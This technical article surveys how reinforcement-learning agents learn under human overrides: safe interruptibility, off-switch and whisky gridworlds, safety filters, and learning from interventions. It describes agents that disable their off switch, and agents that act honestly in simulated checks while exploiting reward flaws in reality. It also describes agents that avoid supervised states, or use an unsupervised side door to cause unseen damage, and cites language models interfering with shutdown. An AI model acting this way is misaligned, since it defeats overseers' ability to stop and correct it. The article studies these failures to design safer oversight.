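The choice of which action to store changes the behaviour because it determines whether the supervisor counts as part of the agent's policy or part of its environment. If the robot stores executed actions, it learns the value of crossing, but if it stores proposed actions, it learns the value of trying to cross while this supervisor is at the doorway. In the second case, "cross" becomes an unreliable action, much as it would be if the doorway were sometimes locked. The value learned from proposed actions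 is more useful while the supervisor is there, but it becomes out of date when the supervisor leaves.

Storing proposals can also give the agent credit for the supervisor's good decisions. Suppose turning back led to a charging station worth 8. The robot would value "back" at 8 and "cross" at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. It would keep proposing to cross and would do well only because the supervisor kept stopping it, so it would depend on the supervisor and never need to learn to turn back by itself.

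*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that on-policy methods must store the action the agent proposed, because the supervisor's action doesn't come from the agent's own policy. They must pair it with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. Off-policy methods can store either action.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested which action to store when training deep networks. Agents learned to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated drone while a program overrode any action it could not prove safe. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times, using the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN and discrete and continuous versions of the on-policy algorithm PPO. When the program replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, storing the executed action lowered the reward,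 most clearly with PPO. Storing the executed action helped when the program chose the nearest safe action instead. The researchers suggest that a nearby action is more likely to be one the agent's policy could have chosen.

They recommend storing executed actions only when the learning method is off-policy. Their best results came from storing the agent's proposed action and subtracting a penalty for the override. However, they measured reward with the safety program still running. An agent that had learned to ignore overrides could score poorly on that measure and still behave as intended once the program was removed.

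### Actions the supervisor never allows

Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, so it fails if the supervisor never allows "cross". Exploration normally meets this requirement, but here the agent learns nothing about crossing by proposing "cross", because the supervisor always blocks it.

The value of "cross" then stays where the designer initially set it. If it started at 0, the robot values the short route at 0 and goes the long way round. If it started at 20 to encourage exploration, the robot values the short route at 20 and keeps returning to the doorway throughout training. In a deep network, the estimate also changes as the network learns about similar states, so the result is presumably even harder to predict.

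Storing the proposed action avoids the problem. Every block then counts as an attempt to cross that earned 0, so the value of "cross" falls to 0 whatever its initial value. But the agent then adapts to the supervisor, and the designer may have chosen Q-learning to prevent that.

### Three experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions on three small problems and stored the executed actions. To maximise reward directly, they used an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps changes that increase the total reward.

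The first problem, Simulation-Oversight, is the researchers' own design. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in 10% of episodes it ends up in the other one. In either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is about to do the real task, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, which loses the agent 3 points.

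The other two problems come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple grids for testing safety. In Off-Switch, the direct route to the goal passes through a square where a supervisor may stop the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by detouring to press a button. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route. Drinking it brings a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are random. Langlois and Everitt biased these random moves away from the goal.

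| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | Yes | No |

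The average rewards are for Simulation-Oversight. They follow from the learned policies and the 10% of episodes that go the other way. An agent that always chose the real task and completed it properly would average 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its ten-million-step runs.

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started close to that honest policy because of the order in which the program broke ties between equal estimates. Training made their results worse. With Q-learning, the reward fell from nearly 2 to nearly −3 as the agent learned to exploit the flaw and the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt use this to argue against the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces behaviour that maximises reward.

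They also say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here, despite their low rewards, because these agents openly try to exploit the flaw and so reveal that the reward is wrong. This is a good argument as long as someone examines the failed attempts and corrects the reward. If nobody does, the agent will exploit the flaw when the supervisor leaves.

The paper gives the number of runs on the two grids as 10 in one place and 15 in another. It reports the same final behaviour in every run, but virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training in Off-Switch. Langlois and Everitt attribute this switching to a fixed learning rate.

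### Why the same agents drank the whisky

In Off-Switch, the agent has an incentive to press the button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a version in which the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nobody stops the agent, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. The supervisor stops the agent in half of all episodes. Even if a stopped episode ended with 0 points rather than a loss, the direct route would average only 21.

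Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leave the possible stop out of their estimates, which are 42 for the direct route and 38 for pressing the button, so they take the direct route. The evolution strategy and empirical Sarsa include the possible stop, so they press the button.

The same calculation leads Q-learning and virtual Sarsa to drink the whisky. They estimate what would happen if the agent drank it and then walked straight to the goal, which would be a good plan if the agent could still walk straight. In both grids, something changes the agent's actions after it has chosen them. An algorithm that ignores such changes in its estimates will ignore them whether they come from a person exercising legitimate control or from the agent's own drunkenness.

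Leike and colleagues had described this as a difference between off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, and on-policy methods, such as Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but still behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends on which next action the update uses.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both grids by storing different actions. When the supervisor overrides the agent, the system stores the executed action, so the agent learns as if the override had not happened. For a drunken stumble, the system stores the proposed action, so the agent learns that its actions have become unreliable. Langlois and Everitt point out that storing the proposed action works only if the change depends on what the agent proposes in that state. This method can't represent the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, who decides about the real task by looking at what the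 policy would do elsewhere. The designer also has to know in advance which changes people intend and which are damage.

Language models have since been tested on text versions of these grids, where a good score can be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models the grid and the available moves but no description of the goal or the rewards. All four did well in Whisky-Gold. In Off-Switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden safety score, against an estimated maximum of about 40, while GPT-5-mini averaged −17.77. But Qwen had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked into the square and, when the supervisor stopped it, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". It left the off switch alone because of this mistake, so its score is little evidence of what it would do if it understood the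 square.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines the aim of making an agent learn as if nobody intervened, and introduces it with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns 0. Going out for a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner intervened only to protect it from the rain.

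Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy:

executed policy = θ × I(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θ × I(s)) × agent's policy

I(s), a number between 0 and 1, expresses whether an interruption should begin in state s, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or because an operator has sent a stop signal. θ is an upper limit on the probability that the interruption then begins. Both are part of the agent. Their product is the probability that the agent switches to the interruption policy once someone has pressed the stop button, not the probability that someone presses it. The rest of the formula is the same as for shared control, with g = θ × I(s). The interruption policy might be to stop moving or to step back from a cliff.

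An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal without interruptions, even though people keep interrupting it. For any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, this must hold for some schedule of θ that rises to 1 over time. Such an agent ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other, the learning rates shrink suitably, and the agent keeps exploring. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't have it. In their counterexample, an agent can get a reward of 1 per step by moving to a second state and staying there, or 0.9 per step by staying in the first. When interruptions in the second state take effect at least half the time, the agent does better by staying in the first state. It then never enters the second state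 and is never interrupted, so a supervisor who counted interruptions could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

Sarsa needs only a small fix, which is to update with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one carried out during the interruption. This version is called Safe-Sarsa, and virtual Sarsa uses the same idea. The result also extends to a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though its loss disappears only on average over time. This agent can't run on a real computer, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist interruption.

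The condition on θ has an awkward consequence. An interruption that always works could prevent the agent from ever trying some action, so θ has to stay below 1 while it rises. One schedule that satisfies the proof is:

θ = 1 − 1/√n, with exploration probability 1/√n

Here n is the number of visits to the state. If I(s) is 1, a call for an interruption on the hundredth visit works 90% of the time, and the agent explores 10% of the time. On the ten-thousandth visit, the figures are 99% and 1%. At worst, the chance of trying any given action falls in proportion to 1/n, which is slow enough that the agent never stops trying it.

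The off switch must therefore sometimes fail by design. If the corridor robot proposed to cross on every visit and the supervisor always told it to stop, this schedule would let it cross about 200 times in its first 10,000 visits. The building's owner might accept that if the hazard were varnish, but not if it were a flight of stairs. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

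Their definition also assumes that the reward describes the task correctly, but the reward in the corridor example leaves out the damage to the floor. A robot that tries to cross throughout training, and then crosses every time once the supervisor has gone, still meets the definition. "Safe" here means that interruptions don't distort what the agent learns from its reward, so the behaviour it learns may still be dangerous.

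Orseau and Armstrong expect that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution. If someone switches a robot off at two every morning, the robot should not resist, but it should first finish what it is doing or put down what it is carrying. An agent that learns as if no interruption will ever happen can't prepare for one.

Later work has changed what "interruptible" covers. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several agents learning at once, where interruptions can alter the joint policy they learn. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any time, and that the agent can't tamper with these controls. It recommends that developers put the controls outside the agent's reasoning,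 which protects the off switch even if the agent has learned the wrong thing about it. The 2016 definition concerns only what the agent learns.

The two approaches can support each other. A protected switch doesn't stop an agent from avoiding the states in which people would use it, as the Sarsa agent did, and an agent that is indifferent in theory may not be indifferent in practice. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2026 evaluation in which some advanced language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

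### Agents trained with deep networks

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state. Many deep learning systems instead adjust a policy directly, and there is less theory about them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, in an extra test with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override favoured whichever actions the agent's policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly proposed the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best two actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of all. It neither learned as if nobody intervened nor adapted successfully to the override.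 Langlois and Everitt leave a full explanation to later work.

A different approach builds indifference into the reward. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents in grids where the agent's actions could affect how long an episode lasted. The reward encouraged the agents to do well for whatever length they got and to choose each available length equally often, and they became nearly optimal on both measures. Such an agent randomises between longer and shorter runs, whereas a safely interruptible agent would take the route that would be best if nobody stopped it.

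In most recent deep learning experiments with overrides, the agent is meant to learn from the overrides rather than be indifferent to them. The overrides come from a safety filter, a program that replaces dangerous actions and stays in place after training. An agent that ignores the filter performs poorly because it keeps trying forbidden actions and the filter keeps stopping it, which can make it jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show this with a small drone that had to follow a path. A policy trained without the filter followed the path badly once the filter was on. A policy trained with the filter, and with a penalty for needing it, flew more smoothly and accurately.

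*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to four-legged robots playing a game in which each tries to get past the other. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained a filter to prevent these failures, then trained the playing policy with the filter running, and kept the same filter during matches. In simulation, this method had the highest win rate against eight other safe learning methods. The policy adapted to the filter without a model of it or any additional reward, because the filter was part of the environment in which it learned.

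Adapting need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a filter can eventually do as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. Wu and colleagues explain that this requires a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. A human supervisor is unlikely to meet that standard. In the robot-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, most takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and an agent that adapts to such a supervisor also adapts to the supervisor's mistakes.

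Storing proposed actions creates another difficulty with continuous commands. Suppose a filter limits a drone's tilt to 10 degrees and the best tilt is 5. Proposals of 15 and 40 degrees both become 10 and bring the same reward, which gives the critic no evidence that one is better than the other. The agent gets no signal to reduce the tilt until it happens to propose one below 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. In one of their illustrations, the agent's proposals never reached the safe range, and the corrected action was not the best safe one.

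They compared two remedies that differ in where they put the filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment and trains the critic on proposed actions. The second treats it as part of the policy, trains the critic on executed actions, and passes the learning signal back through the filter. The second does not share Q-learning's indifference in the corridor, because it also corrects the next action in the update, as empirical Sarsa does. Both remedies therefore adapt to the filter.

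With TD3, the first version did clearly better on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Aliasing did less damage than the theory suggested it might, apparently because a real critic is imperfect and doesn't learn a completely flat estimate. With A2C, an on-policy method that estimates the value of states instead of actions, the two versions make exactly the same updates. How much it matters what the system stores therefore depends on the algorithm, and a result from Q-learning in a small grid may not carry over.

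### Whether the agent should learn from an override

Indifference to overrides gives an agent no reason to avoid them, but it also prevents the agent from learning from the judgement behind them. If the robot in the corridor uses Q-learning and stores the executed actions, the supervisor can turn it back 9,000 times and its preference for crossing will be as strong as it was at the start.

Indifference is the better aim when the reward is correct and the override is temporary or unrelated to the task. The warehouse owner wants the robot to carry boxes whenever it can, not to learn to avoid rain. Indifference is also valuable when people must be able to stop the agent for any reason, because they may need to do so in circumstances nobody foresaw. However, an indifferent agent keeps proposing the same actions, so the supervisor has to keep blocking them.

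Adapting is better when the override is a permanent fact about the agent's situation. A delivery van with a speed limiter should plan its day around the speed it can reach. But the adaptation described so far works only through the reward, and this can teach something quite different from what the supervisor meant. With empirical Sarsa, if the supervisor stops a fraction g of crossings, the short route is worth:

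value of "short" = 10 × (1 − g)

The robot prefers the long route only if g is above 0.4. If a supervisor stops three crossings in ten, the short route is worth 7, so the robot keeps using it. If turning back brought a reward of 7 instead of 0, the original supervisor would make the short route worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3, and the robot would go to the doorway mainly to be turned back. The robot learns nothing about the floor in either case.

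For an agent that uses Q-learning, the choice looks like this:

| Why the executed action differs | What the agent should learn | Action to store |
|---|---|---|
| A person protects the agent during training, and the reward describes the task correctly | To act as if nobody intervened | Executed |
| People may need to stop the agent at any time | Neither to seek nor to avoid being stopped | Executed |
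| A safety filter or speed limit will stay in place | To plan around it | Proposed |
| The agent's own behaviour can damage its controls | To avoid the damage | Proposed |
| The supervisor knows about a harm that the reward leaves out | To stop proposing the harmful action | Neither is enough |

The corridor supervisor belongs in the last row, and also in the second, since someone may need to stop the robot for reasons unrelated to varnish. A designer would want the robot to learn from the block at the doorway without learning to avoid people who might block it. Storing a different action can't achieve both, because the stored reward is the same whether the supervisor was protecting the floor or just wanted to get past.

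One line of work treats the override as evidence about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent's uncertainty about its own objective can affect its incentive to let people interrupt it (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*). A robot unsure whether crossing was acceptable could have a reason to let the supervisor decide, and could take the block as a sign that crossing was unacceptable. As with the robots that infer people's wishes from their orders, this works only if the robot's model includes what people care about.

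## Copying corrections, or penalising what led to them

When the supervisor turns the delivery robot back at the doorway, the robot could learn that it should turn back there, or that something it did earlier was wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides methods for learning from interventions in the same way. Some train the agent on the corrected behaviour and ignore that a correction happened. Others treat the correction as evidence against what the agent was doing. With either kind, the robot can learn something that its reward leaves out.

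### Why copied policies drift

A policy copied from demonstrations can drift, because one mistake may take it into states the demonstrations never show. Suppose it picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the demonstrated states, and a task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the resulting limit:

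extra cost of copying ≤ T² × ε

The agent has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is 25, half the highest possible loss. In some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recording.
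2. That policy performs the task, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The system adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and returns to step 2.

Apart from a constant, the limit for the best policy found this way is:

extra cost of DAgger ≤ u × T × ε

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If u is 3, the limit in the example falls from 25 to 1.5. A driver who drifts out of the lane can usually recover in a few steps, so u is small. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

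Step 3 is hard for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a person would have to give 600 answers for each attempt at a 30-second robot task with 20 actions per second. Goecks and colleagues say that answers given afterwards may not distinguish a slight course correction from a sharp turn.

HG-DAgger avoids these after-the-fact answers by training only on what the human does while in control. It treats an intervention as a sign that the state has become unsafe, and the human's actions as examples of how to recover. In tests on a real car, Kelly and colleagues recorded no collisions or road departures with HG-DAgger, one of each with DAgger, and one collision and six departures with plain copying. They warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

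HG-DAgger also makes some use of the moments when people take over. It measures the policy's uncertainty by how much the outputs of several trained copies differ, and sets a threshold from the uncertainty recorded at the later takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold collided about twelve times as often as cars that started below it. The threshold helps predict where the finished policy will fail, but it doesn't change what the policy learns.

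### Using the steps nobody corrected

Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, also learns from the times when the supervisor does not intervene. If the supervisor lets the robot carry on, the method treats the robot's actions as good enough, though not necessarily the best. It treats an intervention as a sign that the robot has got into bad states.

Because people take time to react, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) counts states as bad from shortly before the human takes over until shortly before the human hands back control. Most of the recovery therefore counts as bad states, even though the human is acting well in them. For example, a driver is right to steer back from the verge, but the state is still bad because the car should not be there.

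Mandlekar and colleagues point out that this method works only with discrete actions. Their own method, Intervention Weighted Regression, suits continuous robot control. It trains the policy to copy both the human's steps and the robot's, taking half of every training batch from each. If the robot took 9,000 steps and the human 1,000, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. They argue that without the robot's steps, the policy can change so much between rounds that it starts making new mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it.

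The extra weight reflects a different idea of what an intervention means. Some parts of a task, such as pushing a coffee pod into a machine, require a precise series of movements. People tend to take over from the robot just before these bottlenecks and hand back control afterwards, so a takeover shows both where a bottleneck is and how to get through it.

The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then added three rounds of corrections. The table gives the final success rates.

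| Training method | Threading a rod through a ring | Making coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58% | 52% |
| More full demonstrations | 77% | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 75% | 70% |
| All steps, without extra weight | 75% | Not tested |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87% | 88% |

These figures come from the best policy saved during each run, so they are probably somewhat high for every method. The comparison between methods is more convincing because the researchers also trained Intervention Weighted Regression on the corrections collected for HG-DAgger, and it still succeeded 87% and 86% of the time. Its advantage therefore came from how it used the data rather than from better corrections.

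It does have an obvious flaw, which is that the robot also learns to copy what it did just before the human had to step in. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, addresses this by sorting steps into demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot steps and robot steps just before an intervention. It takes an intervention to mean that the human has lost trust in the robot. The training rule is:

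maximise the sum of w × log(probability the policy gives to the recorded action)

The weight w is high for interventions and low for the steps just before them. Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots compared with the best earlier methods. Reinforcement learning from the same stored data did worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the human had rescued every failing attempt, so the data contained only successes, which made it hard to learn which actions were bad.

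A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), reduced the need for human help faster than Sirius did. Over three rounds of evaluation, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with *ARMADA* and by 8.8 with Sirius, though *ARMADA* started with more intervention to reduce.

All these methods may infer too much when a person doesn't step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that none of them models why the person chose not to. The person may have approved of the action, or may have thought a small mistake wasn't worth correcting. In weighted copying, a weight of 0 also stops the robot from copying a bad step but doesn't train it to avoid that step.

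### How RLIF turns takeovers into reward

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, does give the robot such a reason. Luo and colleagues use the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning not to get so close. Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so RLIF relies mainly on the driver's decision to step in.

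The procedure is short:

1. The system fills the replay buffer with a few demonstrations, whose rewards are all 0.
2. The robot acts, and the human may take over for a few steps whenever something looks wrong.
3. The system gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, including the human's.
4. An off-policy algorithm trains the robot on all the stored steps, and the cycle repeats.

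The robot gets no reward for completing the task, so an action's value is minus the expected number of takeovers after it, with later ones counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an action makes a takeover unavoidable, and the −1 comes ten steps later, the action is worth −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90.

This can work only if people step in for good reasons. Luo and colleagues describe the supervisor's behaviour as:

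Pr(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q_ref represents the supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, and δ is how much worse than the supervisor's own action the robot's must be before the supervisor objects. Suppose δ is 2, β is 0.95 and the supervisor's action is worth 8. The supervisor takes over with a probability of 95% if the robot's action is worth 5, and 5% if it is worth 7. The judgement is separate from the supervisor's skill, so the model also covers someone who can see that a robot is about to drop a cup but couldn't steer the robot well themselves.

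### What the guarantee assumes

Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one, and set it beside a limit for DAgger:

RLIF's shortfall ≤ min(best − judge, best − human) + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger's shortfall ≤ (best − human) + δε / (1 − γ)

"Best", "judge" and "human" stand for the total rewards of the best policy, the policy behind the supervisor's judgement and the human's own policy. The error rate ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the human's. For RLIF, it is the larger of that rate and the rate at which the action differs from the judge's. If the three rewards are 100, 95 and 60 and the last term is 3, RLIF can fall short of the best policy's reward by at most 8 and DAgger by at most 43, because in RLIF a good judge can make up for a human who acts poorly.

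Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions is a little too strong, because the formulas compare worst cases and RLIF's ε may be larger than DAgger's. However, they give a small example in which both limits are exact.

The proof's assumptions about people matter more. β must be above 0.5, so that takeovers are more likely after bad actions than after good ones, and neither the human's own policy nor the judge's may trigger an objection. Under these assumptions, a robot that avoids objections in every state must choose actions that are at most δ worse than the judge's. This would not follow if the supervisor watched only part of the task, or objected to dangerous actions but not to useless ones.

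### Results with good and poor judges

In the simulated experiments, programs acted as the supervisor. In Adroit-Pen, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeeded. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot had to walk, and a score of 100 matches a very good reference policy. Each figure is an average over three supervisors, whose skill at the task ranged from high to low.

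| Task | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit-Pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walker2d | 104 | 67 | 37 |

On Adroit-Pen, random takeovers cut RLIF's score by more than half, to well below HG-DAgger's, which supports the claim that RLIF learns from the timing of takeovers. On Walker2d, RLIF with random takeovers scored 107, 76 and 19 under supervisors who could score about 110, 70 and 20 themselves. There it seems to have copied the supervisors, probably because only the robot's own steps could receive a penalty.

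HG-DAgger's score of 37 on Walker2d also depended on the corrections it received. When the supervisor stepped in at random and controlled 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger averaged 67. RLIF was still well ahead, but by less than in the table.

Another test kept the supervisor's skill the same and varied how good the judge was. With a supervisor who could score only about 20 on Walker2d, RLIF reached 103 with a good judge, 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one. So a robot can greatly outperform the person correcting it, but only if that person knows when to object.

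Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds and about 20 minutes, the arm put a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. These were good results in 2023, and they showed that the method could work when a person chose when to intervene, at least with a skilled operator on short tasks.

### Who gets the blame in the corridor

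The corridor supervisor steps in only at the doorway, D. A robot that copies the correction learns to turn back there but learns nothing about which route to take from the start, S. If it already prefers the short route, it keeps walking to the doorway and turning back. It earns 0 each time, although the long route would earn it 6.

RLIF penalises a different action, the robot's choice of "short", because that is the step before the takeover at D. While the robot keeps proposing to cross, the supervisor stops it nine times in ten, so "short" gets an average reward of −0.9. "Long" stays at 0, so the robot takes the long route. But RLIF doesn't penalise "cross", because the robot carries it out only when nobody steps in, and the reward is then 0, the same as for "back". If the robot reached the doorway for some other reason, these rewards would give it no incentive to go back rather than cross.

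To put the blame on crossing, the designer can keep the task reward, store the action that the robot proposed and replace the reward with −20 whenever the supervisor blocks it. The value of "cross" is then:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17

| Method | At S | At D | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying corrections | No correction | "back" | May still go to D and turn back |
| RLIF | short −0.9, long 0 | cross 0, back 0 | Takes the long route but has no view on crossing |
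| Penalty of 20 for a blocked proposal, with Q-learning | short 0, long 6 | cross −17, back 0 | Takes the long route and would turn back at D |

The penalty has to exceed 10/9, or about 1.1, for the robot to stop proposing to cross. With a penalty of 1, "cross" would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, still slightly more than turning back. A supervisor who missed more crossings would need a larger penalty.

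Copying and penalties can also be combined, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) do for simulated driving in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*. On steps that the human controls, the policy learns to copy the human's action, while a change to the reward discourages the situations that made the human step in. In the corridor, copying would teach the robot to turn back at the doorway, and an RLIF penalty would teach it not to go there.

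### When the supervisor reacts late

What the robot in the corridor learns from RLIF depends on when the supervisor acts. Suppose the supervisor is slower and pulls the robot back only after it has rolled onto the varnish. The step before the takeover is now "cross", so that step gets the −0.9. After "short", the robot can still avoid a takeover by turning back, so Q-learning gives "short" a value of 0, the same as "long". The robot still learns not to cross, but it no longer learns to prefer the long route.

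In longer tasks, a supervisor's delay in reacting usually puts the penalty on the wrong step. If a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor takes half a second to react, the penalty lands four steps after the mistake. Those four steps may have been sensible attempts to recover. Off-policy learning can carry the penalty back to the mistake if the takeover was unavoidable by then, but the mistake may go unpenalised if a different action afterwards could still have prevented the takeover.

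Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, measured the effect of delayed interventions using simulated supervisors. Their version of RLIF succeeded 62% of the time without delay. With delays of 4 to 20 steps, success ranged from 27% to 46% without a clear trend, and with a delay of 32 steps it was 1%. These delays were fixed, whereas human reaction times vary from moment to moment.

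Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius, in different ways, treat a window of steps before the takeover as bad. A longer window is more likely to include the mistake, but it also includes more steps that weren't mistakes. No single length suits both a supervisor who spots trouble early and one who waits to be sure.

### Avoiding the supervisor

Penalising takeovers rewards an agent for anything that prevents them, even if it then fails at its task. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. The supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF avoided the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

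Their explanation starts from the set of all policies that trigger as few interventions as possible. This set contains only the best policy if the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, but it contains a great many policies, most of which may be useless, if the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state. RLIF has no task reward for choosing among them. The simulated supervisors in Luo and colleagues' tests compared action values in every state, so they would presumably also have objected to pointless hovering.

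The comparison is slightly unfair to RLIF because Pronovost and colleagues used only emergency stops, whereas the original method can also store the human's corrections. But those corrections get a reward of 0, the same as hovering.

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an earlier policy, usually one copied from demonstrations, and penalises departures from it as well as interventions:

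maximise −(interventions) − ω × (difference from the earlier policy)

Suppose the corridor robot's earlier policy chose "long" with probability 0.3, and "short" followed by "back" with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Both avoid the supervisor's penalty if it falls on crossing. With a very small ω, RIFT keeps the two routes in their original proportions, so the robot takes the long route with probability 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 81%. RLIF's rewards don't favour either route.

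RIFT succeeded at least 99% of the time at every delay tested. When the supervisor objected even to the descent speeds of a good landing, the penalty improved the craft's behaviour, teaching it to approach more slowly and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. But RIFT can only draw on what the earlier policy can already do. It brought no meaningful improvement when it started from a policy that was trained only on the intervention signal and succeeded almost half the time.

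Keeping the task reward doesn't solve the problem either if the reward omits something the supervisor cares about. Suppose the corridor also has a side door that leads onto the same varnish, out of the supervisor's sight, and lets the robot complete a delivery for 9 points. With the penalty of 20, the values at S are 0 for the short route, 6 for the long one and 9 for the side door, so the robot uses the side door every time and the supervisor never intervenes. Without the penalty, a Q-learning robot that stored executed actions would have gone to the doorway and crossed the varnish on one visit in ten, so the penalty increases the damage tenfold.

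The same incentive can arise by accident if a takeover ends the attempt and the program records this as a true ending. The critic is then trained as if no more reward could have followed, so a robot with 40 points still to earn learns that a takeover loses it all 40, even if the designer set no penalty. When Pronovost and colleagues trained a policy this way with a penalty of zero, it still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend adding the estimated value of the next state to the update, as if the attempt had continued.

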